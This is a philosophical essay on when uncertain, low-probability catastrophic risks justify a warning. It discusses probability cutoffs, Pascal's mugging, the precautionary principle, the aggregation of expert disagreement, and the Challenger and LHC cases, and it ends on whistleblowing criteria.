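Suppose the dam has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing tonight, and the engineer ignores anything below 1 in a million. That chance is ten times her cutoff, so she takes the hazard seriously. But suppose she then lists 20 different ways the dam could fail, such as a jammed gate, a crack near the left bank or erosion under the base, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of happening. Each is below her cutoff, so she ignores all 20. The dam is as dangerous as before, but she now ignores the hazard because she described it in more detail.

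Smith illustrates the same problem with a man who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half, and the two kinds are equally harmful. If his cutoff is 1 in 15,000, he has to consider the risk of releasing asbestos, but he may ignore the risk of releasing blue asbestos and the risk of releasing brown, because each is 1 in 20,000. Smith adds that using the most detailed description available doesn't help. If the man distinguishes every possible mixture of plaster, wood and concrete dust, every possible outcome of drilling falls below the cutoff, and he has nothing left to base a decision on.

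Barrett avoids this by grouping outcomes according to how good or bad they are. Under what he calls tail discounting, the engineer may ignore a terrible outcome only if the chance of anything at least that bad is below the cutoff. All 20 failures would drown the same town, so she has to add their probabilities, and the total of 1 in 100,000 is too high to ignore.

This solves the problem with the dam, but it can mean that the engineer has to take the letter into account again. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 100 chance of dying out this century whatever she does. Then the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction is far above any sensible cutoff, so the letter's extra 1 in a billion counts. It would be odd if she could ignore the stranger only if humanity were otherwise safe. Barrett therefore prefers to ignore tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. Acting on the letter would almost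 certainly make no difference, so on this view the engineer can ignore it whatever other dangers humanity faces.

Unfortunately, the same view would often excuse people who keep quiet about likely disasters, such as the earlier virus with a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone, because one person's warning is so unlikely to change the outcome.

Barrett discusses a related difficulty. Suppose someone is certain to receive $1,000,000 and ignores any 5-percentage-point change in his chances. (Barrett picks a high cutoff to keep the sums simple.) He will accept a sure $50 to lower his chance to 95%, since he ignores the loss, and then another $50 to lower it to 90%. After twenty such trades he has $1,000 and no chance of the million. A dam owner could similarly let a large risk build up by postponing one small repair every year, if each repair would have reduced the risk by less than his cutoff.

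Barrett replies that fanatics fall into similar traps. That may be a fair defence against fanaticism, but it does not help the town, because someone who adds up ordinary risks, with no view about enormous numbers of future lives, would have done the repairs.

### One risk at a time, or all of them together

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that a theory of how people ought to decide should not include probability cutoffs. They think a cutoff has to apply either locally, to single risks, or globally, to all risks together, and that neither version works.

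Applying a probability cutoff to each risk separately can lead people to ignore a certain death. Suppose a company sells one dose of a medicine to each of 2 million customers and knows that exactly one dose is lethal. Each customer's risk is 1 in 2 million. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, the company could ignore the risk to every customer, even though one of them is sure to die.

If the cutoff applies to all risks together, the company has to count the death, but ordinary people can't use the rule. The engineer would need to find and add up every risk that bears on her decision before she knew whether she could ignore any. People want a cutoff mainly to spare themselves that work, and they seldom have the information to do it.

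Aven and Seif defended cutoffs as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022), the rejoinder, clarifies the original argument. As the title suggests, one way to rescue cutoffs is to add a condition about knowledge, so that people may ignore a risk only if its probability is low and they know enough to trust the figure. This would be an improvement, because an estimate of 1 in 2 million based on decades of readings is a much better reason to relax than a guess of the same figure. But the engineer could still overlook a hazard by dividing it into smaller risks. She might fully understand all 20 ways the dam could fail, and together they would still make a 1 in 100,000 risk.

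The practical defence is more convincing if a cutoff is only a way to save time. Adler argues that nothing else could justify one, since policymakers who could think everything through would have no use for cutoffs. He also says it isn't clear which cutoffs can be justified even this way. An inspector who finds 300 hairline cracks can't write a report on each, so a rule about which ones to skip makes sense. But the rule doesn't excuse her once she has noticed that a particular crack threatens 10,000 people and that reporting it would be worth an afternoon, because she has already done the thinking the rule was meant to spare her.

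### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Smith thinks people are right to ignore some small risks, but not because the probability is low. He compares two ways of getting painkillers for a friend with a headache. One is to drive to the pharmacy, which carries a small risk of killing someone on the road. The other is to enter an innocent person in a lottery, who dies if the single marked ticket is drawn. With enough blank tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill anyone than the drive. Most of us would still happily make the drive and be horrified by the lottery.

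Smith's explanation is that a death on the road would be abnormal. Something would have to go wrong, such as the brakes failing or the driver losing consciousness, and that would need explaining. Drawing the marked ticket would need no such explanation, because one ticket had to be drawn and it could as easily be that one as any other. Smith proposes that a person may ignore outcomes that would need enough special explanation, given her evidence. She then weighs the remaining outcomes using ordinary probabilities. On his view, ignoring abnormal outcomes is optional, so someone who counts every outcome isn't making a mistake.

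Under this rule, a hazard that must be taken seriously can't be set aside by dividing it into more specific outcomes. Smith ranks outcomes by their degree of abnormality, starting from 0 for perfectly normal ones. Explaining how a wall came to contain blue or brown asbestos only requires explaining whichever type is easier to explain, so "blue or brown" has the lower of the two types' degrees of abnormality. So if the engineer has to take the dam's failure seriously, she also has to take seriously at least one of the ways it could fail, however many she lists.

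The rule handles the letter well. It would take an extraordinary explanation for a reservoir to destroy the planet and for a stranger to be the only person who had noticed. Smith gives a similar case, in which a stranger threatens to start a nuclear war unless he gets a wallet. The damp patch is different because it needs explaining, and a leak would explain it. The failure of a well-kept dam might have been abnormal enough to ignore before she saw the patch, but it no longer is.

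Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections by Lundgren and Stefánsson to this view. One concerns two options that are identical except that the second carries an extra ignorable risk. Someone who ignores that risk has no reason to prefer the safer option, which seems silly when choosing it gives up nothing. Smith suggests breaking such ties by counting every risk, including the ignorable ones, so that the safer option wins. A warner should therefore give a warning that has no downside, even if the hazard is abnormal. The tie-breaker doesn't help if the warning has any downside, because the options are then no longer tied.

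Another objection is that illnesses such as Addison's disease are abnormal but cheap to treat, so it would be foolish to ignore them. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. When booking a holiday, someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility that he has Lyme disease. If he finds a bite or develops a rash, the disease is no longer so hard to explain, and he has to consider it.

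The most important objection for catastrophes is that the worst outcomes are often the most abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson's example is radon, a radioactive gas that building materials usually give off in tiny amounts. Very high levels are rarer and more dangerous. Smith says that a low average doesn't make a high reading abnormal, because some samples will be above average and that needs no special explanation. It would be abnormal only if, say, someone had already tested the materials and found them safe. But he accepts that his view lets people ignore some extreme outcomes, and he thinks it should. For example, one of two routes to the shops might pass nearer to some embassies, which makes it very slightly more likely that a shopper will crash into an envoy's car and wreck talks that would have prevented a nuclear war. Smith doesn't think the shopper has to take the other route for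 that reason.

That seems right about supermarkets, but Smith's own unsolved problem is more worrying. Builders have put 20 supports under a damaged roof, which will fall if any one of them fails. They have tested each support carefully, so the failure of any particular one would be abnormal. By Smith's ranking, the collapse of the roof is just as abnormal, and someone deciding whether to move in may be able to ignore it. But if each support has a 1 in 100 chance of failing independently, the roof has an 18% chance of coming down. A dam with 20 well-tested gates could be just as dangerous. Smith points out that also requiring a low probability doesn't help, since people could still divide the collapse into 20 unlikely failures. It might help to group outcomes by how bad they are, as Barrett does, and to let people ignore a catastrophe only if it would be abnormal and the total chance of anything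 that bad is tiny.

Even with that repair, the rule is hard to apply to a hazard with no precedent. It depends on knowing what normally happens, as people do with a drive to the pharmacy. Nobody knows this about something done for the first time, so the warner may not know whether a disaster would need special explanation.

### When is a catastrophe a real possibility?

Work on the precautionary principle suggests looking directly at the quality of the evidence. The principle is, roughly, that people should guard against serious harm before science has proved that it will happen. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. On its own, the principle could justify precautions against any imaginable harm, so its defenders add that the harm must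 be a real possibility. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement", and Stephen Gardiner similarly restricts the principle to realistic outcomes.

This condition and the engineer's formula give different results when a stranger keeps raising the stakes. In the formula, a large enough harm can make up for any drop in probability. On many versions of the precautionary principle, the size of the harm matters only once the evidence meets a minimum standard. Above that standard, a worse harm does justify acting on weaker evidence. The stranger can write 10⁵² instead of 10¹⁶, but the larger number adds no evidence, so his letter still doesn't meet the standard.

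The minimum is less clear. Any evidence that a harm might happen supports assigning it some probability, even if only a vague one. If a "real possibility" is just a harm whose probability isn't too low, the test is another probability cutoff without a stated number. The engineer could then dismiss the dam's failure by dividing it into 20 versions, each too improbable to count.

Shue thinks people should act promptly against a possible massive loss, whatever its exact probability, if they understand well how it would happen, the conditions for it are accumulating, and prevention wouldn't cost too much. He had climate change in mind. Physicists know how greenhouse gases trap heat, and the gases are building up in the air.

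The damp patch meets these conditions fairly well. Engineers understand how water seeping through a dam can carry soil away, widen its channel and eventually make the dam collapse. A damp patch low on the face, particularly if the water is cloudy with soil, may be a sign that this has started. Reporting it takes very little effort, so the engineer should report it even if she can't tell whether the chance of collapse is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

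The stranger's letter is unconvincing because he doesn't explain how a reservoir could crack the Earth's crust. If he had written that refilling the reservoir might set off an earthquake under the town, she would have to take him more seriously, because the weight and pressure of water in large reservoirs have triggered earthquakes before. She could then ask whether there is a fault under the valley and whether small tremors have increased since the water began to rise.

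If every warning had to meet Shue's conditions, though, people would have to keep quiet about some real dangers. Doctors often notice that a drug harms patients long before anyone knows how, and a company that waited to understand the mechanism would leave many patients unwarned. Japan's earthquake advisories also rest mostly on statistical patterns in past events rather than on an understood mechanism. Shue offers his conditions as sufficient to justify action, which leaves room for other kinds of evidence. It seems best to require evidence that would look different if the danger weren't there, whether that is a mechanism with visible signs, a run of similar cases or a measurement. The damp patch meets this standard, but the letter doesn't, since a crank could have written it just as easily if there were no danger.

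Waiting for the conditions to appear can also use up the time in which a warning would help. A dam may collapse within hours of the first visible leak. If the engineer knows that the dam's design makes this possible, she should tell the owner before there is any leak. Raising an alarm at that stage would be absurd, but the owner could install gauges and plan an evacuation route.

A cleverer stranger might invent a mechanism and fill ten pages with the chemistry of rocks, and the engineer might not find the mistake. A long explanation can make a story feel more probable, even though each extra step is another place where it could be false. She needs independent support for the steps, and he can't supply that by writing more pages.

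### Strangers who say the opposite

It may be possible to dismiss the letter without a cutoff or a minimum standard of evidence. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue between Pascal and the mugger.

Their Pascal begins by making his credence fall as the promises grow. He says the chance that the mugger will deliver *x* days of bliss is

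1 / (1,000,000 × (*x* + 1,000))

The expected gain is *x* times this probability, which is always less than a millionth of a day, or about a tenth of a second, so no promise, however large, is worth a wallet. It is natural to give larger promises lower probabilities, because someone who claims to control 10⁵² lives is making a more extraordinary claim than someone who claims to control a town.

The mugger hasn't yet named his offer, and Pascal has guessed that the chance of an offer of *x* days is 1 in 2ˣ. The mugger answers that for any offer of *x* days, 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently promising the same. The extra promises cancel out the low probability of a large offer, so each possible offer adds nearly a millionth of a day to the expected gain once *x* is large. The number of possible offers is unlimited, so the total expected gain is too. Pascal can choose a credence that falls even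 faster as *x* grows, but he admits that his only reason for doing so is to keep his wallet.

A stranger then rescues Pascal by pointing out that he has considered only what might happen if he pays. Somebody else in the alley might reward him with just as many days of bliss for refusing, which is no more far-fetched than the mugger's offer. For every reward that might follow from handing over the wallet, an equally likely one might follow from keeping it, so these rewards cancel out and leave only the ordinary value of his money. Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response, after the old objection to Pascal's Wager that a different god might punish people for believing in the first one.

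The engineer can reply to the stranger's letter in the same way. The stranger says humanity will die out unless she sounds the siren. She can imagine another stranger who says humanity will die out if she does, and she has no more reason to believe one than the other. The two claims cancel out, leaving the certain harm of waking 10,000 people. The reply works however many lives the stranger mentions, because the opposite claim can involve just as many.

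It also matters little that only one of the strangers actually wrote to her. Hiller and Hasan note that a being with almost unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's attempt to get it is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. Similarly, someone who had really discovered that a reservoir could destroy the world would probably have sent measurements, and sent them to more than one engineer.

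Their response also counts hazards that have been divided into many unlikely possibilities. The mugger complains that Pascal could ignore any danger by dividing it this way. He might knock Pascal out in the next few seconds, but he is extremely unlikely to do so at any particular instant. Stepping back makes a knockout less likely at each instant, though, and nothing offsets that, so Pascal steps back. For the same reason, the engineer has to count all 20 ways for the dam to fail. A warning would reduce the deaths from each of them, and this benefit isn't offset by 20 equally likely ways for the same warning to drown the town.

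Barrett thinks it would be "suspiciously convenient" if these fantastic possibilities always offset each other exactly. If sounding the siren were even one part in 10³⁰ more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, then with 10⁵² lives at stake the difference would be worth 10²² lives. Hiller and Hasan could answer that Pascal has no reason to think the balance favours one side, but that doesn't give him a reason to think the two sides are equal. The engineer needs some account of what to do when her evidence doesn't support any particular probability.

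### When the evidence gives only a range

The reliable expert in Kowalczyk's example had too wide a margin of error to show whether a donation was worth making. Kowalczyk also considers evidence that supports a range of probabilities without favoring any one of them. On a popular view, one option is then better than another only if it is better at every probability in the range.

This greatly affects his argument for choosing the unlikely rescue of many people over the certain rescue of a few. If the evidence shows that the chance is at least, say, 1 in a trillion, the argument still works, because a large enough number of people can make up for even that probability. But no number is large enough if the range of probabilities extends towards zero, and the unlikely rescue may then be, at best, no worse than the certain one.

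Suppose the damp patch supports any chance of failure from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20. The engineer's earlier thresholds were 1 in 100,000 for a report and 1 in 1,000 for an evacuation. Reporting is better than silence at every figure in the range, so she ought to report. Evacuation is better than silence at most of them but not at the lowest, so the evidence doesn't yet require it. For the letter, she might say that the chance is no more than 1 in a billion but could be arbitrarily close to zero. On that estimate, she may throw the letter away but doesn't have to.

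But some frightening hazards look like this at first. Suppose a laboratory has altered a virus, and all anyone can say is that its chance of causing a pandemic is between nearly zero and 1 in 100. If warning people is required only when it would be better than silence at every probability in that range, nobody has to warn them. Defenders of the precautionary principle tend to go to the other extreme and plan for the highest probability that the science supports, which here is 1 in 100.

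They seem to be right about disclosures. A scientist can tell the health ministry that the risk could be anywhere from negligible to 1 in 100 and explain why, which is accurate and useful. If she says nothing because the lowest estimate is negligible, she makes the same mistake as an engineer who reports only that the patch is most likely condensation. Closing a city because of the highest estimate alone is harder to justify, at least if better evidence is likely to arrive in time.

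However, the range has to come from evidence. The 1 in 100 for the virus might be based on how similar viruses have behaved. If the engineer made up the 1 in a billion for the letter, the precautionary principle gives her no reason to plan for it.

### Looking into what one may ignore

A hazard can be too unlikely to report and still be worth investigating. Suppose a routine calculation gives the dam a 1 in 2 million chance of failing. That is below the 1 in 100,000 at which the benefits of a report would outweigh its burdens, and below the regulators' threshold of 1 in a million. But suppose the engineer could spend an afternoon on a test that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding a hidden cavity, and that a cavity would mean a 1 in 100 chance of failure. If she found one, she would evacuate the town, saving 50 lives in expectation but causing harm as bad as 5 deaths. The test therefore saves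 about 0.002 lives on average. That benefit is tiny, but it is about 2,000 times the burden of an awkward afternoon, so she should run the test.

An engineer who used the cutoff would have dismissed the hazard before considering the test, even though she would have acted if someone else had run it and found the cavity. A cutoff is therefore at its worst as a rule about what to investigate. It does less damage as a rule about when to sound a siren, since a siren would rarely be justified at such low probabilities anyway.

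Requiring good evidence has a similar drawback, because a dam owner who never installs gauges can always call the danger speculative. Poor evidence should excuse his silence only if he has met his duty to investigate, and that duty requires more effort from him than from a passing hiker.

The engineer may owe even the stranger some effort. She could read his letter once to see whether it contains a measurement or names a fault, and she could also write back to ask for his data. If he sends a rock sample and a map, she should pass them to a geologist, but if he replies only that more lives are at stake than he first thought, she can discard the letter and return to her work on the dam.

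## What if the warner's own experts disagree?

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, recorded how likely people at NASA and its contractors had thought such a loss was. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman noted, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

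The engineers didn't agree among themselves either. Management again put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the company that built the engines estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Anyone at NASA deciding whether to warn the crew would have had to decide which estimate to believe.

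We now know that management was badly wrong. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two of them. If the chance of a loss had really been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. Nobody had that record in January 1986. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but even with a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight, 24 safe flights in a row would happen 79% of the time. Feynman had a better guide in the history of other rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had no crew, and that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought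 to be.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone who gives a very low estimate has an argument for it, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what this does to the probability of a catastrophe. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The experts' figure is only the probability of *X* if *A* is true, written P(*X* | *A*). The probability that matters is

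P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In their example, a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The formula then gives a risk of just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Suppose someone at NASA was 95% sure that management's argument for a risk of 1 in 100,000 was sound, and thought that if it wasn't, the engineers' 1 in 100 was about right. Their overall estimate would be 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 2,000. Almost all of that comes from the 5% chance that the argument was unsound. Lowering management's figure to 1 in a million would barely change the total, but doubling the doubt about the argument to 10% would nearly double it.

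A 5% chance that a disputed safety report is wrong looks fairly ordinary beside the errors that Ord and colleagues describe. They distinguish mistakes in an argument's background theory, in its model of the particular case and in its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 drug doses in 100 wrong, although a patient's life may depend on the calculation. These examples don't give an error rate for safety reports.

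The model used for *Challenger*'s boosters also had problems. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and hot gas had eroded some rings on earlier flights. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, so officials claimed a "safety factor" of three. Feynman answered that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all. Officials predicted the erosion by fitting a curve to scattered data, and some measurements were twice what the curve predicted.

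Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary estimates, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the danger is smaller than the report suggests as that it is larger. But when an estimate is already 1 in a billion, it can hardly go lower, so allowing for mistakes mostly raises it. They also address the objection that their formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody's proof that pencils are harmless is infallible. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, which is the same reasoning that let the engineer dismiss the stranger's letter.

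P(*X* | not *A*), the risk if the argument for safety is wrong, is harder to estimate. Something can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. For the shuttle, the record of other rockets suggested a risk of about 1 in 100 if management was wrong. If that figure had been 1 in a million, a 5% doubt about the argument would have barely mattered. For a hazard without a record, the figure may be little more than a guess, and the formula's result depends almost entirely on it.

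### A disputed estimate that held up

The European physics laboratory CERN faced this problem before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together near Geneva. Some people feared that the collisions could create a black hole, or clumps of "strange matter" that would turn the whole planet into strange matter. CERN convened a group to examine these fears, and its *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) concluded that there was no danger, mainly because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the stars for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, we would see the damage.

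Outsiders weren't satisfied. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), two major journals rejected papers by one of the critics, Rössler, and CERN's scientists never answered him formally, while newer work by the physicist William Unruh weakened the argument of a 2003 safety study. Most of the 2008 group also worked for CERN, whose machine they were assessing. *The Black Hole Case* describes all five members as physicists from CERN's Theory Division, though the group's report lists one of them, Igor Tkachev, under a different affiliation from the other four.

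Ord and colleagues thought the safety report shouldn't settle the question, though they didn't claim that the collider was dangerous. If at most 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the argument was flawed *and* disaster followed had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be under 0.15%, and they saw no case for a figure that low. They also had a precedent in an American collider that had run for five years on a safety argument that treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom then pointed out that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, because there would have been no one left to observe it. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

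The safety case for the new collider was stronger than its critics allowed, because it rested on three successive arguments. In a companion paper, Giddings and Mangano argued that any tiny black holes should evaporate at once, that ones which didn't evaporate should keep an electric charge (and cosmic rays would then already have shown them to be harmless), and that if both of these claims were wrong, dense stars would have been destroyed long ago unless the holes grew too slowly to matter. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. They aren't independent, since the same two people wrote all of them, but three arguments are still much less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes Mangano as speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.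 No argument of this kind can support a figure that low, though "very low" was defensible.

The Earth's survival since the collider began high-energy collisions in 2010 is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the total risk had been 1 in 2,000, the chance of no harm would still have been 1,999 in 2,000, almost the same as if the risk had been 1 in a billion. The low estimate rests instead on the behaviour of cosmic rays and stars.

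So a low estimate can be disputed and still be right, and a warner who raised an alarm over every disputed estimate would have done so over CERN's collider. The engineers who worried about the boosters had seen eroded rings, which they wouldn't have seen if the joints had worked as designed. But the collider's critics had found gaps in an argument, which was a reason to ask physicists to fill them.

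### Five experts and three averages

Often nobody can say which expert is right, and the warner has to combine their estimates. Suppose a hospital with 200 patients stands below a small dam. Moving the patients would kill 2 on average, but would save 100 if the dam failed. Evacuating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 2%. Five experts inspect the dam and estimate the chance at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%.

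| Way of combining the figures | Result | Evacuate? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (add them and divide by five) | 8.2% | yes |
| Median (take the middle one) | 1% | no |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.9% | no |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. For the last row, we multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability. All three methods are respectable, but which one we use determines whether 200 sick people spend the night in ambulances.

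The mean is correct if exactly one of the experts has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that expert. It is then the argument-error formula with five possible arguments instead of two. But the mean gives alarmed experts a lot of influence. The expert who said 30% contributes 6 percentage points, so the mean would stay above 2% even if the other four had said zero.

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. If the most worried expert went from 30% to 90%, the mean would rise to 20% and the median would stay at 1%. Using the median keeps a crank from swaying the hospital, but it would also lead the hospital to discount the one person who had found a cavity in the dam.

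With the geometric mean of the odds, experts get the same result whether they combine their figures before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose all five learn of a new leak that multiplies the odds of failure by ten. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 47% if they combine before accounting for the leak and 29% if they combine afterwards, though the order shouldn't matter. The drawback of the geometric mean is that it gives complacent experts a lot of influence. If the most confident one said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10,000, the combined figure would fall to about a tenth of what it was, and an expert who said zero would bring it to zero.

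For a decision about expected harm, the mean seems the best of the three, at least when each expert might be right. Expected deaths are proportional to the probability, so averaging them over the five estimates gives the same result as using the mean probability. But the five need not get equal weight. Someone who spent a week studying the dam should count for more than someone who read a summary, and perhaps someone whose budget doesn't depend on the answer should count for more than someone whose budget does. Feynman suspected that NASA's managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability partly to keep their funding, though he allowed that they might have sincerely believed their figure.

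Averaging experts' estimates can also discard evidence. Suppose dams like this one have a 1% chance of failing. One engineer finds a leak and raises her estimate to 10%. Another, who doesn't know about the leak, finds a crack and also estimates 10%. Any average of their estimates is 10%. But each discovery multiplied the odds of failure by 11, so if the two are independent, together they multiply the odds by 121, which gives a probability of 55%. The engineers needed to share their findings before anyone averaged their estimates.

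### When the experts have heard each other out

Sometimes the experts have shared all their evidence and still disagree. Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. The conciliatory view holds that someone who disagrees with a peer should move towards the peer's estimate, since she has no independent reason to think the mistake is his. The steadfast view holds that whoever in fact reasoned correctly may keep her estimate.

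The conciliatory view fits a duty to warn better. An engineer can't tell from the inside whether she is the one who reasoned correctly, and if the duty depends on what the available evidence supports, the opinion of a capable colleague is part of that evidence. Conciliation also costs a worried warner less than she might fear. If she says 1 in 100 and her peer says 1 in 10,000, the mean is about 1 in 200. Her estimate has halved, but his has gone up fifty times, so he is the one whose duties may change. (With the geometric mean of the odds they would meet at about 1 in 1,000, and each would have moved by a factor of ten.)

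Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who know each other's conclusions and each other's rationality, can't disagree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, mention doubts about how far this applies in practice, particularly because real people start from different assumptions. The theorem is still useful, because if two experts keep disagreeing by a factor of a thousand, they must have started from different assumptions, or one of them has made a mistake, or they haven't fully taken in each other's reasons, and a warner can try to find out which. One way, recommended by Ord and colleagues, is to have one team estimate the risk objectively and another argue that it is real, then have them criticise each other repeatedly.

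A warner may also leave the figures uncombined and use an imprecise probability, here a range from 0.01% to 30%, as the engineer did with the damp patch. Evacuating the hospital would do more harm than good at 0.01% but not at 30%, so neither evacuating nor staying is better throughout the range. On this approach the hospital may do either, which gives it little help in deciding at midnight. A single expert who is very confident that the danger is low is also enough to prevent a duty to evacuate.

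It is more helpful about disclosures. Suppose that telling the hospital's managers about the dam is only as bad as 0.001 deaths, and that it gives them a chance to save the same 100 patients. The threshold is then 1 in 100,000, and all five experts' estimates are above it. Experts can disagree widely about a probability and still agree that someone should tell the managers. Waiting for the disagreement to end is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which draws on *Challenger* to discuss AI, argues that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is one of the options.

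### Is the disagreement itself something to disclose?

On the afternoon before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned how cold the night would be and feared that the O-rings wouldn't seal properly. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, the company recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The forecast for launch time was about 26. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation, though their engineers still objected.

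*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter of the main report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, found that the officials who made the final decision knew about neither the original recommendation nor the engineers' continuing opposition. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level of management. Another chapter, *The Silent Safety Program*, adds that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The commission judged it "highly unlikely" that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Those facts also included the history of damaged seals and a separate worry about ice on the launch pad, so the commission's judgment doesn't prove that news of the dispute alone would have stopped the launch, though it would at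 least have given the officials a reason to ask questions.

The officials were entitled to know because the decision was theirs. The people at risk should know too, because the official figure can mislead them if they hear it alone. Someone who reads only that the risk is 1 in 100,000 will probably assume that the experts agree, and might think there is a 1% chance that the argument behind the figure is flawed. If the risk would be 1 in 100 given a flaw, she should put the overall risk at about 1 in 9,000. If she learns that the people who work on the machine reject the official figure, she might raise the chance of a flaw to 50%, which would raise her estimate of the risk to about 1 in 200.

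An organisation that publishes one figure has chosen how to combine its experts' estimates, and different listeners could reasonably choose differently. In the hospital's case, someone who reports the median has in effect decided against moving the patients, and the managers may never learn that there was a decision to make.

Feynman wrote that the shuttle's astronauts "should know their risks", and that NASA had a duty to be frank with the citizens who paid for the programme. He complained that NASA's confidence encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. He thought, though, that Christa McAuliffe, the schoolteacher in the Challenger crew, had probably understood the danger better than management implied.

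There are reasonable objections to publishing disagreements. Engineers may speak less freely in meetings if they expect to read their rough guesses in the newspaper, but the organisation can publish the range of estimates and the reasons for them without names. An industry that wants to delay a warning could also hire a few doubters and announce that the science is divided. Publishing the reasons helps here too, because listeners can see how weak the doubters' reasons are. Since somebody always disagrees, the organisation also needs a test for which disagreements to disclose. A disagreement is serious enough when informed people have shared their evidence and their estimates still fall on both sides of a threshold that matters to someone. A dispute over whether a dam's chance of failing is 1 in a billion or 1 in 10 billion does not need to be disclosed. The wording needs care as well, since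 a balanced account of a dispute can itself sound like an alarm, as the judges in the glyphosate case thought.

### Evidence for an impartial observer

If the organisation keeps the disagreement to itself, one of its members may have to consider going public. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, from an online course, presents the best-known guidelines, by the business ethicist Richard De George. On his account, employees may go public if their organisation will do serious harm, they have told their superior, and they have exhausted its internal channels. They *must* do so only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring the necessary change.

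Whether a warning of an uncertain hazard can meet the condition about evidence depends on what the observer has to be convinced of. If the observer must be convinced that disaster will happen, the condition rules out nearly every warning in this field. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers couldn't convince their own managers that the joints would fail, and a stranger probably wouldn't have been sure of it either. If the observer must be convinced that there is a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, some warners can meet the condition. If the observer must be convinced only that the organisation's experts disagree, a photocopy of two estimates is enough. An insider who couldn't prove that a dam was failing might still easily prove that the owner had told the town the risk was "1 in 100,000" while his chief engineer was writing "1 in 100".

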